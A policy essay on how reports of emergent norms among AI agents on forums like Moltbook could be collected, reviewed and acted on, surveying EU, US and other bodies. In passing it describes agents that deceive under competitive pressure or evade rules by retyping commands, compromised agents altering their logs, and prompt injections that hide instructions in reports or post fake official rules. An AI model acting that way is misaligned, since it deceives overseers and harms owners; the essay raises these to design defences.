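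Most existing systems don't accept reports from agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that incident reporting programmes collect information only from humans. It argues that reports from those who deal with locally run agents could help monitor those agents, because no intermediary sees what they do. An owner whose agent ran a stranger's command and leaked customer data would have some of the best evidence, but also a good reason to hide it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) point to confidential reporting in aviation as a way to overcome such reluctance.

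However, an agent's report may not express its owner's view. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled each other more than opinions they wrote after interviewing their owners about the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Habermolt emails owners every week about something their agent has done, and owners can correct it. A channel could also ask owners to confirm a report before treating it as their view.

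Opening the channel to agents would invite mass-produced submissions. The four scripted accounts that flooded Moltbook wrote more comments than the 106,087 reports ASRS received in all of 2023. The simplest protection is to limit how many reports each verified owner may submit, including those from the owner's agents. Unverified agents could submit to a separate queue that reviewers would sample.

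### Checking origin and evidence

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) used a basic evidence check for *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 agent failures and vulnerabilities. They included a case only if they could retrieve a source and quote a passage that established it. They put 52 leads without such support in a separate file and left them out of all statistics. A report about the forum's norm could likewise include links to the threads, exact quotations and dates. If the evidence is incomplete, reviewers can keep the report in case more evidence turns up.

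A quotation shows what an account posted, but not who wrote it. Ruan mentions a breach at Moltbook that exposed 1.5 million agents' access tokens, which could have let outsiders post under those agents' names. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) used input from 23 experts to list what a report about an attack on an agent should contain, including the agent's messages, memory and tools, and who delegated the task to it. They want tamper-resistant records because a compromised agent might alter its own logs. Such records would help reviewers find out whether an agent warned others because its owner told it to. But they are often private, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that voluntary incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the text of its intermediate reasoning.

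The main danger at this stage is that an owner plants a norm. For example, a company that sells a tool for scanning commands could instruct its 88 agents to rebuke anyone who posts a command without using the tool, then report the rebukes as a community norm. A reviewer can test for this by removing each owner's agents from the data in turn. If the rebukes disappear with the company's agents, there is no shared norm. When Kumar and colleagues ran a similar check on their catalogue by leaving out the ten largest sources, the share of cases involving real harm rose from 24 per cent in their main sample to 40 per cent.

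The test fails if the company hides its ownership, which would be easy on Moltbook, where most agents have no verified owner. A channel can require submitters to declare any financial interest, but some will lie. When reviewers can't tell where a norm came from, the governance body should ignore how popular the norm appears and consider only whether the practice is useful. Scanning commands might be a good idea even if the company faked the support for it.

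### Grouping duplicates

Twenty reports about the same threads describe one norm, so duplicate reports would need to be merged. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate cases from 17 kinds of source. They used shared sources, quotations, dates and titles to find likely duplicates, and a person reviewed every proposed match. Merging removed 115 candidates.

Norms are harder to group than incidents because a small change in wording can change what agents have to do. "Don't run strangers' commands", "warn others about strangers' commands" and "don't post commands" could all cite the same threads. If a reviewer merged them, evidence that agents warn each other might be used to support a ban on posting commands, which would also prevent agents from sharing useful ones. To avoid this, reviewers can keep the shared evidence in one file but treat wordings that require different behaviour as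 separate proposals. Submitters should be able to object if reviewers merge their proposal with another.

Grouping reports by norm also makes it harder to flood reviewers with false reports. If an attacker sends 970 copies of one report and 30 honest users each report a different norm, reviewers have 31 groups to examine instead of 1,000 reports. The attacker could instead invent 970 different norms, but each would need its own threads as evidence.

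### Human review

Reviewers have to judge whether the evidence supports the wording and whom the norm helps or harms. If they kept 90 per cent of the correct reports and rejected 90 per cent of the false ones, about ten of the earlier 27 reports would remain. About eight of those ten would be correct, up from one in three before review.

A second reviewer helps most when working independently. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, a second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so the team didn't report how much the two reviewers agreed. A channel could have the second reviewer judge a random sample of cases without seeing the first reviewer's opinion.

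Reviewers also need to hear from people who never submit anything. In an experiment in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI representatives interviewed participants and then jointly drafted three to ten rules for agents that work in swarms. The personas found the rule they most wanted more often in their own group's policy than in another group's. This suggests that such drafts reflect who takes part, so a badly chosen panel would produce a biased draft. On the forum, a panel should include owners whose machines are vulnerable and people whose data those machines hold.

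Even honest submissions can overwhelm the staff. ASRS received an average of 408 reports per working day in 2023. If the two analysts who screen each report spent five minutes each on it, screening alone would take 68 hours a day, the full-time work of about nine people. To manage the load, ASRS staff categorise every report but analyse only some in detail. According to NASA (2021), they issue about 120 to 160 alerts and notices a year and discuss about 36 items with the FAA and accident investigators.

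A channel for norms could set priorities similarly, by the harm a norm might do rather than by how many reports mention it. It could also reserve some time for randomly chosen cases, so that unusual ones still have a chance of being reviewed. Using an AI system to sort the reports would save time, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit agents that file or analyse reports. A report might contain hidden instructions to close every case about a particular company. Software can suggest the order in which to review cases, but a person should decide whether to close one.

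### Four possible decisions

After the review, the body chooses among four outcomes. The examples in the table show what each might mean for the forum's norm.

| Decision | What it could mean on the forum | When it makes sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt as a rule | OpenClaw asks the owner before running a command from a forum post | The danger is serious and a rule would reduce it |
| Prohibit | Moltbook stops agents from hounding every newcomer who posts code | The practice harms members or outsiders |
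| Leave informal | Agents go on warning each other, and nobody penalises silence | The practice works and compulsion would add little |
| Refer elsewhere | Evidence of stolen passwords goes to a body that can investigate | Another body has the necessary powers |

A useful norm can become harmful once it is compulsory, and adopting bodies could easily overlook this. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, demonstrated this with six agents that each received ten tokens per round. Agents could pay tokens into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally. A search program had found a successful rule, which was to pay in all ten tokens and punish anyone who didn't. With a multiplier of 1.5, each agent got back 15 tokens. When the experimenters lowered the multiplier to 0.75 but kept the rule, each got back only 7.5.

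On the study's measure of stability, the imposed rule ranked first at the high multiplier (0.470, compared with 0.332 for agents without rules) and last at the low multiplier (0.477, compared with 0.513). Agents that wrote their own rules could see the current multiplier and did better than those without rules in both cases. But at the high multiplier they did worse than agents under the imposed rule, and in thirty runs across three games they never proposed that members pay to punish each other. The experiment used a single language model, so other agents might behave differently.

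On the forum, about 60 of 200 agents warn others about a risky post. If warnings became compulsory, all 200 would have to post one under every command, including an urgent security fix from OpenClaw's maintainers. Agents could then no longer tell from the warnings which commands were dangerous. A rule that makes the software ask the owner before running a command would give the same protection and keep the warnings informative.

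A trial run can reveal some problems before a rule takes effect. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that shared a resource saw a simulated preview of each proposed rule before voting on it. In two versions of the game, they passed about a quarter of all proposals, but only 4 of the 248 whose preview showed a member being removed. They also passed 4 of the 69 that could remove a member but didn't do so in the preview. These numbers are too small to show that the preview made the difference, but the 69 proposals are evidence that a short test can miss a harmful power. A governance body could therefore try a rule in one submolt for several weeks and state beforehand what result would end the trial.

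### Reasons, deadlines and the body that never answers

The body should publish its decision with the evidence and its answers to the main objections. In the forum's case, it might explain that it adopted the owner prompt because commands had been used to steal passwords, and rejected compulsory warnings because they would make the useful ones harder to notice. Published reasons let others spot mistakes and help later submitters judge whether their case is different.

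A body may also not reply. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, ASRS sent 130 alert bulletins in its first quarter of operation and received responses to 108, or 83 per cent. From 1999 to 2006, the yearly response rate to its alerts and notices was 24 to 36 per cent, according to an old ASRS briefing page. Recipients other than manufacturers answered more often, at 32 to 82 per cent. Some recipients may have fixed a problem without writing back. But NASA cannot require them to do either, so even this successful system does not impose on recipients the duty to respond that a channel needs.

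*Infrastructure for AI Agents* found the same gap in AI, where no mechanism committed governments or companies to respond to the incidents that civil society groups collect. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues note that this duty applies only when there has been harm, so it doesn't cover a vulnerability that has harmed nobody. Most emergent norms would fall outside it for the same reason.

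A deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), a proposal within a team of agents passes once a majority of the relevant teammates have commented. If they don't, it passes anyway 180 seconds after its last edit. This lets a small team keep working, but it would be dangerous for rules that bind strangers, because an attacker could keep the reviewers busy until the time ran out. A safer response to a missed deadline would be to leave the rules unchanged, publish the case as unanswered and refer it to another body.

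*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes similar escalation steps for experts who assess AI companies from within. They would take a serious concern to a senior employee first, then to an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to the government. The paper concedes that escalation outside the company may be hard to establish while the assessments are voluntary. The same is true of a channel for norms. Until a law or contract requires an answer, bad publicity is the main penalty for ignoring a report.

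### Returning the decision to the agents

A governance body should send its decision to agents through a software update or the platform's instruction file, with a digital signature that the agents' software can check. If the body announced the decision only in a forum post, many agents would never see the post, and those that did would learn to obey posts that claim to be official. An attacker could then post a fake rule requiring every agent to run a certain command.

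*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives an illustrative example of rules, proposals, refusals and log entries in a structured form that software can read. The example doesn't test whether agents comply. A similar entry for the forum could contain the condition (a command comes from a forum post), the required action (ask the owner), an exception for signed OpenClaw updates, an expiry date and a link to the reasons.

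Where the rule takes effect also matters. Ruan cites work by Ying and colleagues in which agents under competitive pressure learned to deceive, and expects such agents to treat institutions as obstacles to get around. An agent with the rule in its instructions might retype a command and treat it as its own. A check in the program that executes commands would be harder to avoid. Owners running an old version would lack the check, so the maintainers would need to find out how many have updated.

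### Appeal and expiry

Owners, submitters and outsiders whom a rule affects should all be able to appeal. To prevent agents from filing endless appeals, the body can require each appeal to include new evidence or an unanswered objection. At the IETF, a technical error is always a valid ground for appeal. People who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal.

Adopted rules also need an expiry date, because the models behind the agents change quickly. The IETF sets one for its drafts, and the version that Resnick (2013) posted in March expired after 185 days. If an adopted rule lasted about as long, someone would have to show twice a year that it was still needed. The owner prompt, for example, might become pointless once OpenClaw could safely run unknown commands in isolation.

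Agents have no choice but to follow the rule, so their continued compliance wouldn't show that it is needed. The maintainers could test whether it is by switching the prompt off for some agents in a sandbox and counting how many dangerous commands they run. An expiry date creates the risk that a useful rule lapses because nobody remembered to renew it. Public notice a month before expiry and a single short extension while a decision is pending would each reduce that risk.

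### What could start before agents have lasting identities

Some of these safeguards require persistent identity, meaning an identifier that links an agent to the same owner even when the owner opens new accounts. A simpler version of the channel could start without persistent identity.

| Part of the channel | Possible now | Needs persistent identity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submission | Reports from researchers and verified owners | Limits that an owner can't evade with new accounts |
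| Evidence | Public threads and declared interests | A reliable count of independent owners |
| Protection of reporters | A neutral body that removes names | Immunity that depends on a clean record |
| Return of the decision | An optional OpenClaw setting | Checks on which agents follow the rule |

Moltbook could partly implement the features in the right-hand column because 214,000 of its agents are verified. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from a workshop with the Brookings Institution, recommends standard identifiers for agents and ways to report incidents before they spread.

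Persistent identity makes it harder to protect reporters. ASRS can destroy names because each report describes a hazard that others can check, but whoever runs a channel for norms needs to know whether 60 warnings came from 60 owners or from one. A neutral body could keep the names and tell the decision-makers only that the warnings came from, say, 14 owners and four models. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even aggregate figures can leak information, because an attacker who adds carefully designed fake reports may be able to work out what a competitor submitted. Publishing ranges instead of exact numbers would make this harder.

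### A trial of the whole channel

NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Researchers could better measure how well a channel for agents works, because they can create communities whose norms they already know. Some communities would develop a useful norm and some a harmful one, such as rebuking agents that report problems to their owners. Others would have a norm planted by a single owner, or no norm at all. The researchers would randomly assign each community's reports either to the full channel or to an ordinary inbox with the same number of staff hours. Reviewers wouldn't know which norms were real, and a separate team would try to overwhelm and deceive them.

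| Measure | What to count |
| --- | --- |
| Time to response | Days until a reasoned decision, including cases that never get one |
| False adoptions | Planted or non-existent norms that become rules |
| Harmful norms caught | Harmful norms that the body prohibits or refers before they do a set amount of damage |
| Useful norms lost | Good practices that the body prohibits or never considers |
| Cost | Staff hours per decision |

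The response time must include unanswered cases. Otherwise, a body that answers 30 per cent of reports within 20 days and ignores the rest could claim a typical response time of under 20 days. False adoptions and harmful norms caught also need to be read together, because a body could avoid all false adoptions by rejecting every norm, or catch every harmful norm by prohibiting them all.

The trial wouldn't need to be very large. If the inbox caught half of the harmful norms and the channel caught 80 per cent, about 39 harmful norms in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Rare mistakes are harder to rule out. A channel that adopted none of 30 planted norms could still have a true error rate of almost 10 per cent.

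If the channel did well in the first trial, a second could test the owner prompt with volunteers on Moltbook by counting the harmful commands their agents run. If the ordinary inbox did just as well in the first trial, the extra stages wouldn't be worth adding, and a governance body would do better to hire people to answer its mail.

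## Which bodies could receive such norms and act on them

A researcher who has documented the forum's norm against running strangers' commands could report it to at least six organisations. OpenClaw's foundation maintains the software, Meta owns Moltbook, and the model developers train the language models behind the agents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an initiative on standards for agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published a framework for agents.

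None of the six has both a duty to decide on a reported norm and the power to enforce its decision.

| Body | What reports it takes | From whom | Must it reply? | Whom it can bind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenClaw Foundation | Bugs, vulnerabilities and proposed code | Anyone | No | Nobody, but it sets the software's defaults |
| Meta | Complaints about posts and accounts | Owners and the public | Only to notices of illegal content in the EU | Every account on Moltbook |
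| Model developers | Reports of misuse and unsafe behaviour | Customers and researchers | No | Customers of their hosted models |
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents, complaints and expert alerts | Model providers, companies that build on their models, and a scientific panel | It must answer letters, but needn't decide on them | Providers of general-purpose models |
| NIST | Comments on its drafts and questions | Anyone | No | Nobody |
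| IMDA | Feedback on its framework | Anyone | No | Nobody, through the framework |

### The software, the forum and the models

OpenClaw's foundation has operated since 8 July 2026, according to *OpenClaw Foundation*, a page on the job-listing site Simplify. OpenClaw names ten full-time staff, of whom six are engineers and four handle partnerships, finance, community and recruitment. None has the stated task of receiving reports about how agents treat each other.

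The foundation can't bind owners, because the software's licence lets anyone change it. But it chooses the default settings, which many owners probably leave alone. If a new release asked the owner before running a command from a forum post, the change would reach much of the community without compelling anyone. The foundation's partner Tencent already has a direct channel for sharing vulnerabilities with it. A similar channel for reporting agents' practices would need little more than a form, a member of staff and a promise to answer.

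Meta has more direct power because it can close accounts, change the posting limit and rewrite the instruction file that agents read when they join. TechRadar reported that Moltbook's founders moved to Meta's AI laboratory after the purchase. In NDTV's *Meta Acquires AI Agent Network Moltbook That Sam Altman Once Mocked*, a Meta spokesperson praised the site's "always-on directory" for connecting agents, so Meta may care more about the directory than about the forum's customs.

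The EU's Digital Services Act requires Meta to answer some reports. A company that hosts content for users in the EU must let anyone report illegal material, then tell them what it decided and how to contest the decision. The researcher could use this procedure to report a post that spreads malicious software, but not to report the norm itself, because it isn't illegal for agents to warn each other.

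Model developers can change how agents behave through training, and they can refuse service to owners who break their terms. But each developer reaches only the agents that run on its own models, and OpenClaw works with models from several companies. AI Frontiers describes a proposal for "model deployment cards", on which developers would report how agents behave after release. The proposal came out of a workshop that the Center for AI Safety hosted in August 2026 with Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins. The cards could reveal some shared practices, but developers would still have no duty to respond to an outsider who had found one.

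### What the EU's AI Act lets people report

The AI Act offers several routes for reports, with different rules about who may use them.

| Provision | Who reports | What the report concerns | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The AI Office receives the report, and the article sets no deadline for a response |
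| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days |
| Article 85 | Anyone | A suspected breach of the Act | The national authority must take the complaint into account |
| Article 89 | Downstream providers, which build AI systems on a model | A suspected breach of the Act | The AI Office may look into it |
| Article 90 | The scientific panel, a group of independent experts | A model that poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that meets the test for systemic risk | The Commission may investigate |

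A model counts as having systemic risk if it has especially powerful capabilities, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

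Article 73 comes closest to a channel, because it obliges one party to report and another to act. Providers normally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, ten if someone died, and two if it disrupted critical infrastructure. But a provider has to report only if it finds that its own system caused the incident, or probably did. If a hundred agents from different providers each contribute a little to a data leak, every provider may reasonably conclude that its own agent didn't cause it.

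Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argued in January, in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, that the Commission's guidelines on Article 73 don't suit incidents among several agents. They expected the guidelines to take effect in August. In July, however, the EU's Digital Omnibus law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*), so this route is of little use for now. An OpenClaw agent that sorts its owner's email wouldn't be high-risk anyway, unlike one that screens job applicants.

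A company that sells an agent built on somebody else's model can complain under Article 89. It has to name the model's provider and explain which part of the Act the provider has broken. The forum's norm doesn't break any part of the Act, so the company would have no grounds for a complaint.

The researcher could also write to the AI Office. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, anyone who writes to an EU institution in one of the EU's official languages must receive an answer in that language. The Office could satisfy this right by replying that it has read the report, without considering whether the norm deserves adoption.

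### Whether the panel could report a practice of many agents

An alert from the scientific panel is the most promising European route, because the panel doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. After an alert, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine model providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

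Article 90 is hard to apply to such norms because it refers to "a general-purpose AI model" that poses a risk, and each alert must give a point of contact for the provider concerned. Suppose that models from five providers each run 20 per cent of the agents in a large online market, and all the agents follow a harmful practice that survives as long as at least 60 per cent of them follow it. If two providers retrain their models, 60 per cent of the agents still follow the practice and it continues. It collapses only when a third provider does the same, so each provider can truthfully say that changing its own model alone would not end the practice.

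The panel could send an alert about each of the five models. A model can "pose" a risk without being its only cause, so each alert could describe what the model contributes when it runs alongside the others. This reading seems defensible if the panel can point to something in each model that sustains the practice, such as a tendency to follow the majority. It is much weaker if the risk comes from the market's design or the owners' instructions. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the powerful capabilities of general-purpose models, and a provider could argue that a custom among agents isn't a capability of its model.

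Size is another obstacle. A risk at EU level has to affect the EU market or society as a whole, and a risk from a forum with a few thousand active agents would hardly qualify. The panel also cannot recommend a useful norm, since its alerts can only concern dangers.

The EU could solve the first problem by letting the panel report a practice shared by systems built on several models, without naming a provider at fault. The Commission would also need the power to coordinate the response, because retraining one model at a time wouldn't stop the practice in this example.

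*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) identifies the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interaction between agents. The paper compares agents to ships and recommends registries and central incident reporting.

Maritime law includes a duty to investigate reports, which a channel for norms among AI agents lacks. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country with clear grounds to believe that a ship isn't under proper control may report this to its flag state, the country where the ship is registered, which must then investigate. This works, when it does, because each ship sails under one flag, but a practice shared by agents with different owners has no equivalent of a flag state.

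### Standards and guidance outside the EU

In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative to help agents act securely for their users and work together, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three parts: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

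NIST asked the public for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on agent identity by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised clients to take part early because such standards can later influence government purchasing and financial supervision. A norm included in a NIST standard could therefore affect many owners, even though NIST can't enforce anything. But each consultation closes on a fixed date, so it would miss any norm that agents develop afterward.

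In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework of voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Srinivasan (2026) describes it as the first government framework aimed specifically at agentic systems. The framework warns that coordination among agents can have unpredictable results.

Other governments now recognise the same danger, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A Chinese standards committee, for instance, lists false statements that spread from agent to agent, deadlocks between agents, and overloaded resources. An official who used such a list to sort reports might find no category for a cartel or a helpful warning, because the list covers only failures and both of these work as the agents want.

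Industry has its own standards bodies, such as the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation formed in late 2025. Nalley (2026) announced in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that 97 companies joined when membership opened. Nalley chairs the foundation's board and works for Amazon Web Services. The foundation could write a useful norm into the protocols that agents use, but companies dominate its membership, while many agents' owners are private individuals.

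### Behaviour that belongs to no single deployer

In August 2026 the Australian government published the most detailed official account of this problem, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything, but it identifies who, if anyone, could act on each risk.

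The report sorts agent systems by the rules the agents share. A single organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may agree on common rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment with no common authority. The report lists "emergent-norm formation and lock-in" as a risk in open environments. An informal practice becomes hard to change once enough agents follow it, and it can outlast the agents that started it. Newcomers then take it for a normal feature of the environment.

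One of the report's examples comes from AI Village, a long-running project in which the organisation Sage lets agents work together. When asked to contact outside agents, the village's agents built a public GitHub page with conventions for how to approach them, which they revised when other agents had trouble. Sage can instruct its own agents and GitHub can remove the page, but neither governs all the agents that might adopt the conventions.

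The report also explains why an investigation may find nobody to hold responsible. Better logs help when records are incomplete or hard to interpret, but not in cases of "diffuse causation", where harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable and responsibility lies with the whole set of agents. The report leaves it to lawyers to decide whether existing law can deal with such cases.

The report also notes that the operator of a shared marketplace can monitor all the agents in it, but nobody is in a position to do this in an open environment. Nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent or to halt a failure that spreads across platforms, either. An operator that tried to halt such a failure might also face legal claims for the interruption. The report suggests that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise a shared identity system, but says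 that none has taken this on.

This supports the argument that a channel is missing, but the report treats emergent norms only as a risk, and its remedies would detect or stop them. A body that followed the report closely would be poorly prepared to act on a useful warning, though well prepared to deal with a cartel.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution reached a similar conclusion after holding a workshop for 40 experts. The foundation's *New Memo* summarises the resulting advice under five headings: identify agents, evaluate how they interact, monitor them continuously, report incidents early, and reward responsible behaviour. The rewards could come through liability law, insurance and purchasing rules. For example, an insurer could charge owners less if their agents ask before running unknown commands, which would spread the forum's norm without a new law.

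The summary doesn't specify who should receive the reports. In its invitation to a follow-up seminar on 10 September, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation still asked which actors should be responsible for developing, carrying out and overseeing these measures. *Governing AI Agents*, a paper from March 2026, also recommends incident reporting and an open process for standards on identifying agents. These proposals broadly agree on the measures but don't settle who should be required to carry them out.

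### Whether legal fiduciary duties would oblige anyone to act

Some people in these organisations have legal fiduciary duties, but those duties mostly concern other matters and so do little to fill the gap.

Company directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and these can include a duty to make sure they hear about problems. After a 2015 listeria outbreak from ice cream made by the American company Blue Bell killed three people, a shareholder sued the directors. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2019 because the board had allegedly made no effort to set up a system to keep itself informed about food safety. By analogy, directors whose business depends on AI agents might have to make sure they hear about collusion among those agents, since it could expose the company to prosecution.

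But this duty mainly concerns breaches of law that threaten the company. It wouldn't require directors to consider a useful norm, or a lawful practice that harms outsiders. Outsiders couldn't enforce the duty either, because a claim for breaching it belongs to the company and its shareholders.

OpenAI's main business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also consider the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty. The directors of a charity such as the OpenClaw Foundation owe loyalty to its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can intervene if they violate that duty. The foundation's purpose is to keep OpenClaw open and independent, and it could do this without reading reports about norms.

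Lawyers and financial advisers owe similar duties to their clients. If an adviser's agent started buying whatever other agents on a forum recommended, the adviser would have to find out whether this served the client. The adviser wouldn't have to warn anyone else's clients, and might have a reason to keep quiet if the practice was profitable.

Each of these duties protects a particular beneficiary or purpose, while a norm helps or harms many unconnected people. A fiduciary body in Parsons' sense, which guards a whole community's values, would therefore need an explicit mandate.

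### Extending an existing body

The main argument for using an existing body is that it already has staff and legal powers. It may also have an overlooked duty to respond to petitions. In the United States, anyone with an interest in a matter can petition a federal agency to issue a rule, and the agency must normally give brief reasons if it refuses. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can write rules against unfair or deceptive business practices, so an agent's owner could petition it to require agent software to ask before running strangers' commands.

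Petitioning an agency can be effective, but it is slow, and AI agents could develop and abandon many norms before a petition is resolved. In October 1999 a group of private organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in September 2003, and the Supreme Court found its reasons inadequate in 2007.

Existing bodies also tend to see only their own part of the problem. The AI Office looks at models, Meta at its forum and NIST at standards. International law doesn't cover the gaps between them, since, as Ruan points out, the Council of Europe's convention on AI places obligations only on states.

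### Creating a new one

A new body could take reports about any platform or model and consider useful norms as well as harmful ones. It could also separate conflicting jobs. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* includes accountable authority and functional differentiation among its seven principles for institutions that govern agents. Here, those two principles would suggest that one group should collect and check reports, another should decide what to do about them, and both should be accountable to somebody.

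A new body for agent norms would lack power. NASA's reporting system for pilots has no power to change a runway, but the aviation regulator pays for it and discusses its findings with it. The new body would need a similar sponsor. Otherwise, Meta could ignore its letters, as it can already ignore those of other organisations.

A norms body could also win support by being useful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates for secure websites and became almost universal. A norms body could likewise offer tested settings that agent owners install to prevent theft. This would work for norms that help the owner who adopts them, but not for a norm against flooding a forum, which each owner gains by ignoring.

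### Relying on the platform owner

Meta could act fastest. It has the posts and account data, and it could test a new rule in one submolt within days. It also has good reason to stop agents from stealing passwords, because owners would leave a dangerous forum. An outside body may add little for norms like this, where the platform and its users want the same thing.

A conflict of interest would arise if agents on Meta's platform began to warn each other against sharing their owners' data with the company, because Meta would control both the norm and the procedure for reporting it. Meta could dismiss the report, or weaken the norm before anyone reported it. For example, if an agent reads ten randomly chosen posts per visit and one post in five carries the warning, it has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one warning. If Meta changed the ranking so that only one post in 50 in the feed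 carried the warning, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. Meta wouldn't have deleted anything, and an outsider might conclude that the agents had lost interest.

Giving the channel to a separate foundation wouldn't be enough by itself. The OpenAI Foundation is legally separate from OpenAI's business but shares all but one of its board members with it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). OpenClaw has a milder version of the same problem, because Steinberger makes the project's main decisions and also leads a team inside OpenAI, a major donor to OpenClaw's foundation.

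Meta already funds a more independent arrangement, the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta has promised to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, and to respond publicly to its policy recommendations within 60 days. If Meta extended this promise to norms on Moltbook, it would have a duty to reply, which none of the six bodies has today. However, the promise did not prevent Meta from changing its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025 without its usual procedure, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily.

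Several further safeguards would make it harder for Meta to bury an unwelcome norm:

- Submitters send each report to an outside body and to Meta at the same time.
- Meta publishes every change to its ranking, posting limits and instruction file, so that observers can check whether a norm faded after one of them.
- Independent researchers receive a random sample of all posts, including those that the feed rarely shows.
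- Nobody with a financial interest in the outcome reviews the report.

The best arrangement for Moltbook would probably combine the three options. An independent body would receive the reports, Meta would have to answer them publicly, and reports of harmful practices would also go to a regulator. The first two parts need only a contract and modest funding, so they could start before any law changes. The contract should also require Meta to regularly deposit copies of the forum's public posts with the independent body. Meta told existing users in March that they could stay temporarily, and if it closed the site, the evidence for any norm there could disappear.
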